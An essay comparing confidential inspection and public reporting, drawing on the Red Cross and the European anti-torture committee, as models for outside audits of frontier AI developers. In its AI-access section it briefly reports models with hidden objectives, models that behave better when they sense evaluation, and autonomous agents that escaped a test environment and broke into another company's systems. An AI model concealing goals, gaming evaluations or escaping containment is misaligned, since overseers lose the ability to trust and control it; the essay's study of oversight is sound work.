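# Confidential inspection and public reporting as models for outside oversight of AI developers

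## Two ways for an outsider to check an institution

Outside oversight is the examination of an institution by people who do not work for it. Accountants audit companies, inspectors visit prisons and food factories, and human rights researchers document what governments do to their citizens. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), now face demands for outside oversight too. Evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models or review a developer's safety practices, are negotiating with these companies over who gets access, what they may examine and what they may publish.

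Outside checks are difficult mostly because the institution holds the evidence. A prison governor has the cells, the registers and the prisoners, and an AI company has the models, the logs and the employees who know whether somebody skipped a safety test. An outsider who wants to see any of this needs either the institution's consent or a legal power to look. Without either, the outsider has to rely on what is available elsewhere, such as former inmates, public products, court papers and satellite photographs. An institution that is free to refuse can also set conditions for access, usually that the outsider stay silent or at least give it a say in what they publish.

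### Confidential inspection and public reporting

In a confidential inspection, an institution lets an outsider in, and the outsider reports the findings to the institution and not to the public. This model relies on private persuasion. The visitor sees the conditions first hand and explains what is wrong to the official who can change them. Because they talk in private, the official can admit a fault without losing face and can take credit for fixing it. The visitor returns later to check again. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits detainees on roughly these terms, partly because, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, private talks let its staff deal with abuses while they are happening.

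In the other model, public reporting, an outsider publishes findings whether or not the institution agrees. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, works this way. Its researchers interview victims and witnesses, check their accounts against government records or satellite images, publicise the results through the news media and then take them to officials. Naming and shaming is public reporting that identifies a wrongdoer in order to put pressure on it. Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones*, describes it as publicising a country's violations and urging reform. Much public reporting does no shaming. A scorecard that ranks AI companies on safety may praise some of them, and a paper may report a model's error rate without accusing anyone.

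Publicity changes conduct by making misconduct damaging to the offender. Kinzelbach and Lehmann (2015), in *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?*, point out that shaming is public by definition because it needs an audience. They describe pressure on a government from below, where its own citizens organise, and from above, where other states and international bodies take up the case. The damage may be reputational (allies or customers leave), political (voters and legislators react) or legal (a prosecutor or regulator opens a case). Some scholars think the offender weighs these consequences and complies when they become serious enough. Others think a government that starts with tactical concessions to quiet its critics may slowly come to accept the rule it was breaking.

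Practitioners argue about the choice more bluntly. Kinzelbach and Lehmann quote Catherine Ashton, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, who told the European Parliament in 2010 that private talks can achieve more, partly because the other side can take the credit. They also describe Khadija Ismayilova, an investigative journalist in Azerbaijan who expected to be arrested in 2014 and left a letter for foreign sympathisers. Her answer to anyone offering only private diplomacy was "Thank you, but no," because she wanted people in Azerbaijan to know that they had support abroad.

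That disagreement is partly about effectiveness and partly about whom the oversight is for. If the only goal is to get an official to fix something, confidential inspection may well work better, at least when the official is open to persuasion. But if other people need to know what is going on so that they can act for themselves, confidentiality fails them even when the official listens. Outsiders also can't tell a successful inspection from a useless one, since the findings of both stay secret. Public reporting is limited by access. The reporter can publish only what is visible from outside, and the institution may respond to an embarrassing report by cutting off access.

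*Humanitarian Diplomacy* (2019), an essay written from inside the Red Cross, treats the "quiet" approach of confidential dialogue and the "loud" approach of outrage as complements. This view is convenient for an organisation that practises the quiet approach, but it is plausible, because an official who fears public campaigners has an extra reason to listen to a confidential visitor.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

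Real arrangements rarely match either model exactly, so it helps to examine their parts separately. The same five questions apply to a prison visit, a treaty inspection and a safety review at an AI company.

1. Who grants entry? The institution may consent, or a law or treaty may give the inspector a right of entry, which means that the institution may not refuse each visit. Frontier developers mostly let evaluators in by choice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that they typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

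2. What may the outsider see? A visitor who sees only the three cleanest cells learns very little about the prison. Brundage and colleagues give the same warning about AI audits: with a narrow enough scope, a company can keep its commitments in form and not in substance.

3. Who receives the findings? "The institution" and "the public" are only the two ends of a range. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary, with the auditor's word that the summary is fair.

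4. Who controls publication? An inspected company may hold a redaction right, the power to remove non-public information from a report before it comes out. Editorial control goes further, since it lets the company approve, change or block the evaluator's conclusions. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because a conclusion can survive intact while the evidence for it disappears.

5. What happens when the institution refuses, or does not improve? The outsider might go public, tell a regulator, walk away or do nothing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to borrow a rule from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal. A campaigner who never had access has nothing to withdraw, and can only publish again and look for a bigger audience.

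The fourth question needs care because a company can hold very strong powers over a report and barely use them. In October 2026, METR, a US nonprofit evaluator, assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of its conclusions. Readers can know what powers a company had and how it used them only if the evaluator has permission to disclose this.

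The two models can also be combined. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *When do NPMs enter into dialogue with authorities?*, some national detention monitors discuss a draft report face to face with the authorities, publish the final version and then keep talking about the recommendations. The AI industry is trying another combination, the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic announced such access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said that METR would publish its results. Because the access is similar to a confidential inspector's but the results are meant to be public, most of the argument is about who may redact what.

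### What outsiders want from an AI developer

The first kind of access is to the organisation's practices, documents and people. Brundage and colleagues list internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs, records of computing use, and interviews with staff. If a company has promised not to sell any model until it has passed certain tests, an auditor with the test records and the decision log can check whether staff followed that rule for a particular release. Brundage and colleagues give this as an example of what an audit lasting several months could confirm. A review lasting a few weeks and based largely on the company's own statements could miss a gap between the written policy and what people did.

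Outsiders also want model internals, meaning everything about a model that an ordinary user cannot see. These include its weights (the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine its answers), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer), its unedited reasoning text and the details of its training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only prompt the model and read its replies, as a paying customer does, did not.

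The last kind is incident data, which consists of the logs, transcripts and internal records of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Goyal and colleagues discuss a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To work out why, an investigator would want records of what the agents wrote and did before they escaped, and of what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. The developer holds most records of this kind. The only external investigation took place in OpenAI's offices.

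These three are poor substitutes for one another. Someone with a model's weights can run new experiments on it, but those experiments will not show who approved its release. Meeting notes may show that managers worried about a model, but not whether they were right to.

### Why companies guard this material

The most common concern is trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that AI companies feared embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But the same information can be both a trade secret and safety evidence. How a company trains its models, and how fast they are improving, would interest both competitors and risk assessors. METR's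 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

Outside access also creates a security risk. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and each additional person or laptop with access gives a thief another way to get them. Brundage and colleagues mention sabotage as well as theft, and suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. Evaluators have also developed their own safeguards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it under a codename.

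Privacy rules also limit who may see some datasets, and export controls may keep certain information from foreign nationals. A company has a self-interested legal reason for caution too, because a written finding that it knew about a fault would be very useful to anyone suing it.

Finally, some of the information could help people do harm. A full account of how a safeguard works would also help anyone trying to get around it, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and it offers evaluators deep access instead.

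Some of these are reasons to keep outsiders out, while others are only reasons not to publish. Misuse is mostly a reason not to publish, since a vetted reader who keeps quiet gives no help to a criminal. The same goes for trade secrets, as long as the reader keeps quiet and does not go to work for a competitor. Byrne (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee, relied on this distinction in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* when asking Anthropic to show the committee METR's unredacted text in confidence. Confidentiality is a weaker answer to theft and legal exposure, because both risks can grow as soon as an outsider comes in and starts writing things down.

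### Why detention is a useful comparison

Prisons and AI laboratories pose much the same problem for an outside inspector. Both are closed to the public. Torture happens mostly where the state holds people out of public view, and a developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company. The people in charge of either institution have reasons to hide what happens there, such as fear of prosecution or of lawsuits and lost business. Outsiders also cannot observe the harm directly, since a prisoner in isolation cannot call a journalist and a near miss during testing may leave no trace outside the company's logs. Inspectors who get inside can still be misled. Guards can clean up a wing before a visit, and Goyal and colleagues note that models are becoming aware of when someone is evaluating them, which raises the possibility that they behave better under test.

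Detention monitors have also tried confidential inspection, public reporting and several combinations of the two over decades of work, while AI evaluators have been working for only a few years.

The comparison has limits. A government usually has weaker legitimate reasons for secrecy than an AI company does, because a photograph of a cell gives no advantage to a rival prison. Prison visitors can also speak to victims in private, and they know fairly well what to look for, since a doctor can recognise the marks of a beating. AI evaluators often lack any such standard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. If that is right, confidentiality does more harm in AI than in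 prisons, because other researchers need the evidence to work out what inspectors should look for.

Prisons and AI developers also differ in who is at risk. A prison visitor's silence can protect the detainees, who may suffer if the authorities expel the visitor. With a frontier model, many of the people at risk are members of the public, who cannot read a confidential report.

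## The Red Cross and confidential prison visits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private Swiss association, founded in Geneva in 1863. Its role in wartime comes from the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians. It first helped prisoners of war in 1870 and began visiting their camps during the First World War. In 2004 its delegates visited 571,503 detainees in more than 80 countries, according to *Protection of detainees* (Aeschlimann, 2005). Aeschlimann ran the ICRC division responsible for these visits, so his is an insider's account. Later monitors, including the European anti-torture committee, copied the ICRC's visiting conditions.

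### From the first meeting to the report

The ICRC's right to enter a prison depends on the kind of conflict. In a war between states, its delegates have a right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians, and according to the ICRC's *What we do for detainees*, a government that stops them breaks humanitarian law. In a civil war, or in unrest that falls short of war, the ICRC may only offer its services, and the government or armed group may refuse. By Aeschlimann's estimate, about three-quarters of the situations in which the ICRC was visiting detainees were not armed conflicts. So its delegates mostly got in by agreement, which was sometimes oral and sometimes a formal treaty, as in South Africa in 1995.

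The ICRC negotiates the details of each agreement but treats five conditions as non-negotiable.

1. Delegates may see every detainee whom the agreement covers.
2. They may enter every part of the premises that detainees use, including punishment cells and interrogation rooms. Otherwise guards could hide people during the tour.
3. They may come back as often as necessary. A single visit does little lasting good, and delegates need to see the same people again to learn whether anyone punished them for talking.
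4. They may talk in private with detainees of their own choosing.
5. The authorities hand over a full list of detainees or let the delegates compile one.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions allow no exceptions to the private interview, a rule that Aeschlimann traces largely to one disastrous visit. The 1929 Convention had provided for interviews without witnesses only "as a general rule". In June 1944 an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, toured Theresienstadt, a camp-ghetto from which the Nazis sent Jews on to Auschwitz. Fletcher's *Introduction* to Jean-Claude Favez's history of the ICRC and the Holocaust describes how the SS prepared for the visit with flowers, an orchestra and guides. SS officers escorted Rossel throughout, and he could not speak to the inmates alone. He did not grasp what the place was, and Nazi propagandists then used his report.

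A visit normally begins with a meeting where the prison's managers explain how the prison runs and what has changed since the last visit. The managers then show the delegates around the premises. The team may include a doctor, an engineer or a nutritionist. Private interviews with detainees take up most of the visit. Delegates choose where to hold them, perhaps in a cell or the exercise yard, and set no time limit within reason. Because one person's account may be mistaken or partial, they compare it with other sources and with what they saw themselves. At a closing meeting, they give the managers their findings and recommendations. They pass on a detainee's account only if the detainee agrees.

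After the visit, the ICRC reports its findings up the chain of command, first in working papers and then in summary reports. Delegates also record the names of detainees they think are at risk and ask for them on the next visit. Patricio Bustos, whom Chile's military government imprisoned in 1975, credited this registration with helping to keep him alive, because his captors knew that the ICRC had his name and had told his family. The ICRC chose to publish his testimony, but the mechanism he describes is believable and doesn't require a public report.

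Each ICRC report is for the authority that receives it and carries a notice forbidding publication without the ICRC's consent. The ICRC quoted this notice in a brief to a US military commission, which Just Security (2013) posted online. Officials may share a report within their ministry and with other parts of the executive that have to act on it, but not with courts or the legislature. The ICRC expressly includes parliamentary committees in this ban. A similar rule would have blocked the House of Commons committee's request to read METR's unredacted text in confidence.

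### Reasons for silence, in the prison and in court

The ICRC's main reason for confidentiality is access. Aeschlimann had no doubt that promising confidentiality makes entry easier, particularly to places where officials do not want outsiders. Detainees need the promise too, because a prisoner who describes a beating has to trust that the story will not reach the guards or a newspaper in a form that identifies the prisoner. ICRC staff also travel through war zones without armed escorts, and they are safer if every side believes they are not collecting evidence for its enemies.

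All of this is plausible, but it comes from the people who run the system. Aeschlimann concedes that persuasion works only where there is at least some political will. In Mobutu's Zaire, the state gave its prisons practically no budget, and prisoners had to pay for essentials or die. Officials in that position may welcome an engineer who can fix the water supply. Where ill-treatment is deliberate policy, the delegate is reporting it to the officials who ordered it.

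Confidentiality would mean little if a court could order a delegate to testify. In 1999 the prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked the judges whether a former ICRC employee could give evidence about things he had learned at work. The judges said he could not, because the 188 states that had ratified the Geneva Conventions had accepted the ICRC's working methods, including confidentiality, and the ICRC could not do its job without them. The protection was absolute, so the judges did not weigh it against the interests of justice in the case. Judge David Hunt agreed with the result but did not want the ruling to exclude ICRC testimony forever, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting.

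Under Rule 73 of its rules of evidence, the International Criminal Court may not use ICRC information unless the ICRC agrees or has already made it public. If the judges think the material is very important to a case, they must consult the ICRC, but the ICRC still decides. Prosecutors and defendants may use the same facts if they obtained them independently. No other organisation received this privilege. The ICRC (2016) counted 103 countries that had given it legal immunities by April 2015. ICRC staff must keep what they learned confidential even after they leave.

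The ICRC defends the privilege with an example. Suppose a court in a foreign fighter's home country uses ICRC material to convict him. The armed group he fought for, in another country, may then stop talking to the ICRC and close its prisons to delegates, which would harm prisoners with no connection to the trial. The argument is reasonable, but the privilege may also prevent a torture survivor, or a defendant whose confession came from torture, from using the best record of what happened made at the time. The ICRC says it can agree to disclosure in exceptional cases, and that only it can judge the risk.

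### When the ICRC will speak out

The ICRC publishes its rules for going public, partly so that governments can predict what it will do. Under its *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event* (2005), the ICRC stays silent on the condition that the authorities commit to taking its recommendations into account. If private talks fail, it may quietly ask another government, or anyone else with influence, to press the offender, as long as it expects them to keep the matter confidential. It may also complain publicly about the state of the dialogue without describing the abuses, partly to stop people from reading its silence as approval.

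Public condemnation is the last resort. The ICRC defines it as a public statement that acts attributable to a party to the conflict violate humanitarian law, whether or not the public already knows about them. All four of these conditions must hold:

1. The violations are major, and either repeated or likely to be repeated.
2. Delegates saw them, or reliable and verifiable sources establish that they happened and how extensive they were.
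3. Private approaches have failed to stop them, along with any efforts to mobilise others.
4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The fourth condition leaves the ICRC a lot of room for judgment, because nobody can be sure beforehand whether publicity will help a prisoner. The guidelines add that the ICRC has a greater responsibility when it witnesses very serious events that the public doesn't know about. A later policy (ICRC, 2013) goes further by allowing the ICRC, in exceptional cases, to denounce major violations even when it has no hope of a tangible result.

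The ICRC can also suspend its visits. If officials release only the favourable reports, or use a report in a misleading way, it reserves the right to publish everything it has on its dealings with them. This threat is useful because a passage without criticism in one report proves very little. Delegates may not have seen every cell, a detainee may have refused consent, or the ICRC may have chosen to concentrate on problems it thought officials would fix.

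### The appeal that the ICRC did not make in 1942

The ICRC faced the hardest case for its method long before it wrote these rules. In *Dialogue with the past*, a 2002 speech, Bugnion, then a senior ICRC director, had no doubt that the ICRC's leaders knew of the Nazi genocide by the summer of 1942. On 7 November that year, Carl Burckhardt, a leading member of the Committee, confirmed to the American consul in Geneva that Hitler had ordered the Reich cleared of Jews. Burckhardt made clear that this meant killing them, since there was nowhere to send them.

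The ICRC had tried private requests. On 24 September 1942 its chief delegate in Berlin asked the German Foreign Ministry, without success, to allow visits, letters and parcels for civilians whom Germany had deported from occupied countries. The ICRC also wrote to the German Red Cross, which was in practice run by the chief medical officer of the SS.

Meanwhile the Committee drafted a public appeal about the bombing of civilians, the blockade, deportations and massacres, and prisoners of war not protected by the 1929 Convention. The draft did not mention Jews explicitly. According to Fletcher, a majority of the 23 members favoured some kind of appeal but disagreed about its form. The Committee dropped the appeal on 14 October. Even the appeal's strongest supporters thought it would change nothing. The Swiss government feared provoking Germany, and Philipp Etter, a government minister who also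 sat on the Committee, spoke against the appeal.

Members also feared that Germany would repudiate the Geneva Conventions and shut the ICRC out of the prisoner-of-war camps. They had reason to worry, because the Soviet Union had not signed the prisoner-of-war convention, and vast numbers of Soviet prisoners were dying of hunger, cold and disease in German hands while the ICRC could do nothing for them. Western Allied prisoners, by contrast, received more than 24 million parcels through the ICRC during the war (Farré, 2012, *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*).

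So the silence did protect something, but those who stood to gain from it were prisoners of war, not the people the Nazis were murdering. The ICRC had almost no access to the concentration camps and none to the extermination camps, so an appeal could hardly have lost it visits there. In January 1943 Germany agreed to let it send parcels to some foreign detainees, but only to those whose names and locations it knew, which left out anyone the Nazis had sent to an extermination camp. The size of this operation is uncertain. Farré uses 751,000 parcels for deportees as the lowest and likeliest estimate, while the ICRC elsewhere gives a little over 122,000 for the concentration camps.

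It is unclear whether an appeal would have saved anyone. After working through the ICRC's archives, Favez concluded that it should have spoken out. But the draft appeal did not name the victims, so publishing it would have been a weak test of publicity. Bugnion thought the ICRC's timidity in its private approaches was worse than its lack of public condemnation. The Committee's leaders did not take the matter up at a high level until the summer and autumn of 1944, and nobody went to Berlin to confront Hitler or Himmler. This criticism is very damaging because confidential persuasion was supposed to be the ICRC's strength.

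This decision became a scandal slowly. Criticism began when the war ended, and the ICRC opened its archives to Favez in the 1980s. Bernard Kouchner, a co-founder of Médecins Sans Frontières, used the wartime silence to justify a more outspoken kind of aid work. In 1995 the ICRC's president publicly called the failure to speak out a moral defeat. Maurer (2015), then president, repeated the judgment in *Remembering the Shoah* and went through the old excuses: that speaking would achieve nothing, would end the ICRC's existing access and would damage its neutrality. He said the ICRC "drew inexcusably false conclusions from perfectly valid observations" because it treated Nazi Germany as an ordinary state that sometimes broke the law.

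### Two leaked reports on American detention

In Iraq the ICRC had the access it had lacked in 1942. During 2003 its delegates visited people detained by the US-led coalition. In October, at Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad, they found that interrogators were keeping prisoners naked in dark cells. The delegates broke off the visit, complained to coalition officers and demanded an explanation. In February 2004 the ICRC gave the coalition a report on its 2003 visits, which described a pattern of ill-treatment during interrogation that was in some cases "tantamount to torture".

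In April 2003, after the ICRC complained privately about the treatment of prisoners under interrogation at a camp in Umm Qasr, interrogators there stopped the systematic use of hoods and plastic handcuffs. Outsiders know of this success only because somebody leaked the report. At Abu Ghraib, private complaints did not end the abuse. The US Army opened its criminal investigation in January 2004 because a soldier, Joseph Darby, handed over photographs that the guards had taken.

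The *Wall Street Journal* published excerpts from the report on 7 May 2004. CBS had broadcast the photographs nine days earlier, so the leak probably did not cause the hearings and courts martial that followed. But it did add evidence about who was responsible. The report described similar conduct at several sites and proved that the coalition had received warnings months before the public heard anything. Without it, the abuse in the photographs could have been attributed to a few guards on one night shift.

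The ICRC objected to the leak all the same. Aeschlimann worried about the effect on detainees, and that other governments might value the ICRC's discretion less or think it had changed its methods. He listed earlier leaks of prison reports from Algeria, Greece, Pakistan, Chile and Iran, and noted that the press had also obtained findings on Guantánamo Bay, the American detention camp in Cuba. The United States did not expel the ICRC in response, and visits to Guantánamo continued. That is some evidence against the worst fears about leaks, although a government with a free press and a large stake in the Geneva Conventions is probably less likely than most to expel the ICRC over a leak.

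The other leaked report concerned 14 men whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had held in secret prisons abroad. For years the ICRC had asked the US government about such prisoners without success. In May 2006 its president publicly deplored the refusal of access, a sort of complaint about dialogue that the 2005 guidelines allow. President George W. Bush acknowledged the secret programme that September and moved the 14 to Guantánamo, where delegates interviewed each man in private.

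The ICRC found the men's accounts strikingly consistent, though they had had no chance to confer. They described suffocation by water, confinement in boxes, beatings and days without sleep. In February 2007 the ICRC sent the CIA's acting general counsel a report that called this treatment torture. Before the leak, the report had little visible effect on policy. In July 2007 Bush signed an order that let the CIA programme continue under new rules. The programme ended when Barack Obama took office. On 22 January 2009 he ordered the secret prisons closed and required American agencies to notify the ICRC of anyone they detained in an armed conflict and give it timely access to them.

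The journalist Mark Danner published long extracts from the report in the *New York Review of Books* in March 2009, and the full text appeared in April. The prisons had already closed, so the leak cannot have closed them, but it let Americans learn that for two years the government had held a finding of torture from the body with the strongest claim to judge. During that time, officials kept assuring the public that the United States did not torture. The Justice Department released its legal memoranda on the interrogation methods that April, in response to a lawsuit, and later reviewed the CIA's conduct without charging anyone over these interrogations.

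### Governments that refuse entry

The ICRC offers confidentiality to persuade governments to admit its delegates, but some still refuse. Aeschlimann states that the ICRC does not comment on detention where it has not seen the detainees for itself. A government that keeps delegates out therefore avoids the private report and most of the risk of a public one. The ICRC can complain about being refused access, but it cannot describe conditions inside from first-hand knowledge.

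Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Diakonia's *Opinion on ICRC Access to All Places of Detention Where Protected Persons* (2024) concluded that such a refusal violates humanitarian law and raises serious concern about ill-treatment. Israeli human rights groups took the matter to the Supreme Court in February 2024, and the government repeatedly asked for more time to answer. Hamas did not let the ICRC visit the Israeli hostages in Gaza. The duty to admit the ICRC does not depend on the other side's behaviour, though supporters of the Israeli policy pointed to Hamas's refusal. In October 2025, after Hamas had freed the last living hostages, Israel's defence minister signed an order barring visits to detainees whom Israel classes as unlawful combatants, citing security.

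The ICRC has never had full access to prisoners of war in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, although its right to visit them in a war between states is beyond dispute. In July 2022 an explosion killed dozens of Ukrainian prisoners at Olenivka, in Russian-occupied territory, and Russia did not let ICRC delegates see the survivors. That October, as Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was accusing it of not trying hard enough, the ICRC announced that it had visited hundreds of prisoners across both sides but could not reach thousands more. It said that blaming it for the refusals did not help the prisoners. It was still pressing for full access in 2025.

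United Nations human rights monitors got some of the evidence without entering a Russian prison, by interviewing Ukrainian prisoners after Russia had released them. The great majority described torture or other ill-treatment. The interviews could inform the public and support prosecutions, but they came too late to protect the people interviewed, and the monitors could not reach anyone still in prison.

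### The charge of complicity

The Euronews opinion piece *The Red Cross is failing Jews again* (2023) quoted Maurer's speech about 1942 against the ICRC and accused it of losing its moral compass a second time after 7 October. Ukrainians and Palestinians have made similar complaints on their own behalf. The general charge is that a visitor who sees abuse and says nothing in public makes the abuser look respectable. The charge has some merit, since Aeschlimann himself lists a favourable image among the reasons governments accept visits.

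The ICRC answers that its delegates raise violations directly with the people responsible, so confidential dialogue is not silence or approval. It says that visiting a prison does not endorse it, and it talks to armed groups on the same principle, because they control the checkpoints and the cells. It argues that going public could end the visits and leave detainees with no outside contact. Aeschlimann adds that the detainees his colleagues met mostly wanted not to be abandoned and cared less about publicizing their situation.

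That last point seems to me the strongest reply, at least where delegates can return and check on the same people. It gives much less support to a decision like the one in 1942, when the victims never met a delegate and had nothing to lose from publicity.

The ICRC eventually opens its archives, so historians can judge some of its private work, but according to *A balancing act* (2019), the general files open to the public ended at 1975. For anything more recent, people outside the ICRC and the governments it deals with have to rely on the ICRC's own account, the memories of former detainees and occasional leaks.

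## Inspectors with a legal right of entry

The ICRC needs a government's permission for most of its prison visits. In the 1970s Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Geneva lawyer and banker, proposed a treaty under which governments would give that permission once, in advance, for every place where they hold people. The Council of Europe, the organisation of European states that established the European Court of Human Rights, adopted such a treaty in 1987, the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture. The United Nations did not adopt one until 2002.

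The convention created the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), whose members include doctors, lawyers and prison specialists. Every state that joins must let them into any place where a public authority holds people against their will, from police cells to psychiatric hospitals. The CPT also adopted the ICRC's confidentiality. Kicker, an Austrian law professor who served as the CPT's vice-chair, describes confidentiality in *Partners to the Committee for the Prevention of Torture* as both the system's foundation and its main barrier. She noted that people who sent the committee evidence of abuse never heard whether anyone had used it.

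### From visit to publication

The CPT announces the country and year of its periodic visits. In April 2026 the CPT (2026) named eight countries for 2027, including Turkey. It also makes ad hoc visits at shorter notice, and in June 2024 it gave Azerbaijan a week. Naming the country reveals little about where delegates will go, because they may visit a police station they never mentioned. A government may ask for a delay on a few grounds, such as national defence or serious disorder in a prison, but the convention does not let it refuse a visit outright.

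According to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026), the committee made a record 22 visits in 2025, covering 69 police establishments and 74 prisons. That is roughly one visit to each member state every two years, so delegates will never visit most police stations in Europe.

At the end of a visit, the delegation meets ministers or senior officials, gives them its first findings and asks for immediate action on anything urgent. The full committee later adopts a written report and sends it to the government, which replies in writing. Most governments engage with the findings, but the CPT complains that several become defensive when a report describes police violence. They cite the laws against such abuse as if those laws proved it could not happen.

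The report and the related letters and talks are confidential, but the CPT must publish the report, along with the government's comments, if the government asks. Under the ICRC's rule, by contrast, a government may not publish a report without the ICRC's consent. The government cannot edit the CPT's conclusions, but it can normally keep the whole report secret.

Most governments have chosen to publish the CPT's reports. When the CPT gave an account of its work in 1996, 44 of its first 60 reports were public. In *Strengthening torture prevention mechanisms in Europe*, Gardetto (2011) counted 241 out of 291 by August 2010 and named Russia as the only persistent objector. The trend is probably due in part to pressure from other governments' choices, since a government's refusal starts to look like an admission of guilt once most of its neighbours publish.

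A growing number of states now voluntarily agree in advance to publish every report. San Marino became the eighteenth in 2025, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed in early 2026. Gardetto, a Monegasque politician reporting to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, had wanted to make this compulsory but let each state delay a report by up to six months to start fixing the problems first.

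Advance consent to publication is valuable because a government that reads each report before deciding whether to publish it will be most tempted to withhold the worst ones. The published reports then make detention look better than it is. An AI company and an evaluator could avoid the same problem by agreeing on the terms of publication before anyone knows the findings.

### When the CPT speaks without consent

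Article 10(2) of the convention lets the CPT make a public statement against a government's wishes if the government fails to cooperate or refuses to improve matters in line with the CPT's recommendations. A government that gives inspectors full access can therefore still receive a statement if it refuses to make improvements. The CPT must first give the government a chance to respond, and two-thirds of its members must then vote for the statement. Unlike the ICRC's rules, the article does not require the CPT to decide that publicity would help the detainees.

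The CPT's list has eleven statements from 1992 to July 2024. A twelfth, on Russia, followed in November 2024, and the CPT's news pages showed no others by mid-November 2026.

| Year | State | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Turkey | Torture in police custody |
| 1996 | Turkey | Torture in police custody |
| 2001 | Russia | Detention in Chechnya |
| 2003 | Russia | Detention in Chechnya |
| 2007 | Russia | Detention in Chechnya |
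| 2011 | Greece | Prisons and the detention of migrants |
| 2015 | Bulgaria | Police violence and prison conditions |
| 2017 | Belgium | Care of prisoners during strikes by guards |
| 2019 | Russia | Torture in the North Caucasus |
| 2021 | Bulgaria | Psychiatric hospitals and care homes |
| July 2024 | Azerbaijan | Police torture and refusal to cooperate |
| November 2024 | Russia | Refusal to cooperate |

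The CPT regards a public statement as a last resort and prefers to open the procedure for making one and see whether the government acts. Gardetto found that this threat often led governments to talk more seriously and to carry out old recommendations. The statements themselves often proved "rather toothless" unless other parts of the Council of Europe took them up, which they mostly had not done. In 2009 the CPT complained that the relevant bodies did not even put its statements on their agendas.

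His evidence came partly from former CPT officials, and outsiders can't check it because a successful threat normally stays secret. The comparison is also biased against the statements, because governments that give way to the threat never receive one, which leaves only the most stubborn cases. Statements do sometimes precede reform. In 2019, two years after the CPT criticised Belgium for leaving prisoners without basic care during strikes, Belgium passed a law requiring a minimum level of service in its prisons.

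### Turkey: late publication

The CPT had visited Turkey three times by December 1992, when it issued a first statement concluding that torture in police custody was widespread. The government had sent its views on 16 November, and the CPT considered them before voting. The second statement took longer. The committee opened the procedure after a visit in October 1994 and published the statement in December 1996. It needed to return to the same subject four years later, which suggests that the first statement had achieved little.

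Turkey kept admitting delegates during both disputes and later began publishing the CPT's reports. The first, released in 1999, covered a 1997 visit (CPT, 2025). In 2007 Turkey published five reports on visits between 1990 and 1996, so the public read the findings of the 1990 visit about 17 years after it took place.

Torture in Turkish police stations became less common in the early 2000s. Turkey had become a candidate for membership of the European Union in 1999, and it cut the time police could hold suspects and gave them earlier access to lawyers. The CPT had recommended such changes for years. But the prospect of membership gave the government its own reason to make them, so nobody can say with confidence how much the two statements contributed.

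Publication then slowed again. In 2025 five reports were still secret, including the one on a visit weeks after the attempted coup of July 2016. Turkey released four of the five in October 2026. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe anti-torture body reports beatings, electric shocks and prolonged isolation* (2026), from a group of exiled Turkish journalists, summarises two of them, on visits in 2021 and 2024. Prisoners made credible allegations that officers, including senior staff, had kicked them and beaten them with truncheons. Some described beatings on the soles of their feet, and some of the incidents took place in areas without cameras.

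Almost six years passed between the 2021 visit and publication. During that time, the Turkish authorities had the findings and could have acted on them, but lawyers, legislators and journalists could not use them.

### Russia: visits without publication, then no visits

Russia admitted the CPT for 30 visits between 1998 and 2021 but agreed to publish only four of the 27 resulting reports. The visits still seem to have done some good. In *Russia leaving European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (2025), an interview by the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT), the Russian campaigner Olga Sadovskaya says that the CPT's reports directly influenced conditions, and mentions less overcrowding, new heating in the prison colonies of Mordovia and better rules on restraining psychiatric patients. Sadovskaya campaigns against torture, so she has no obvious motive to flatter the Russian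 prison service. But Russia was also under pressure from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to make similar changes, and she does not separate the two effects.

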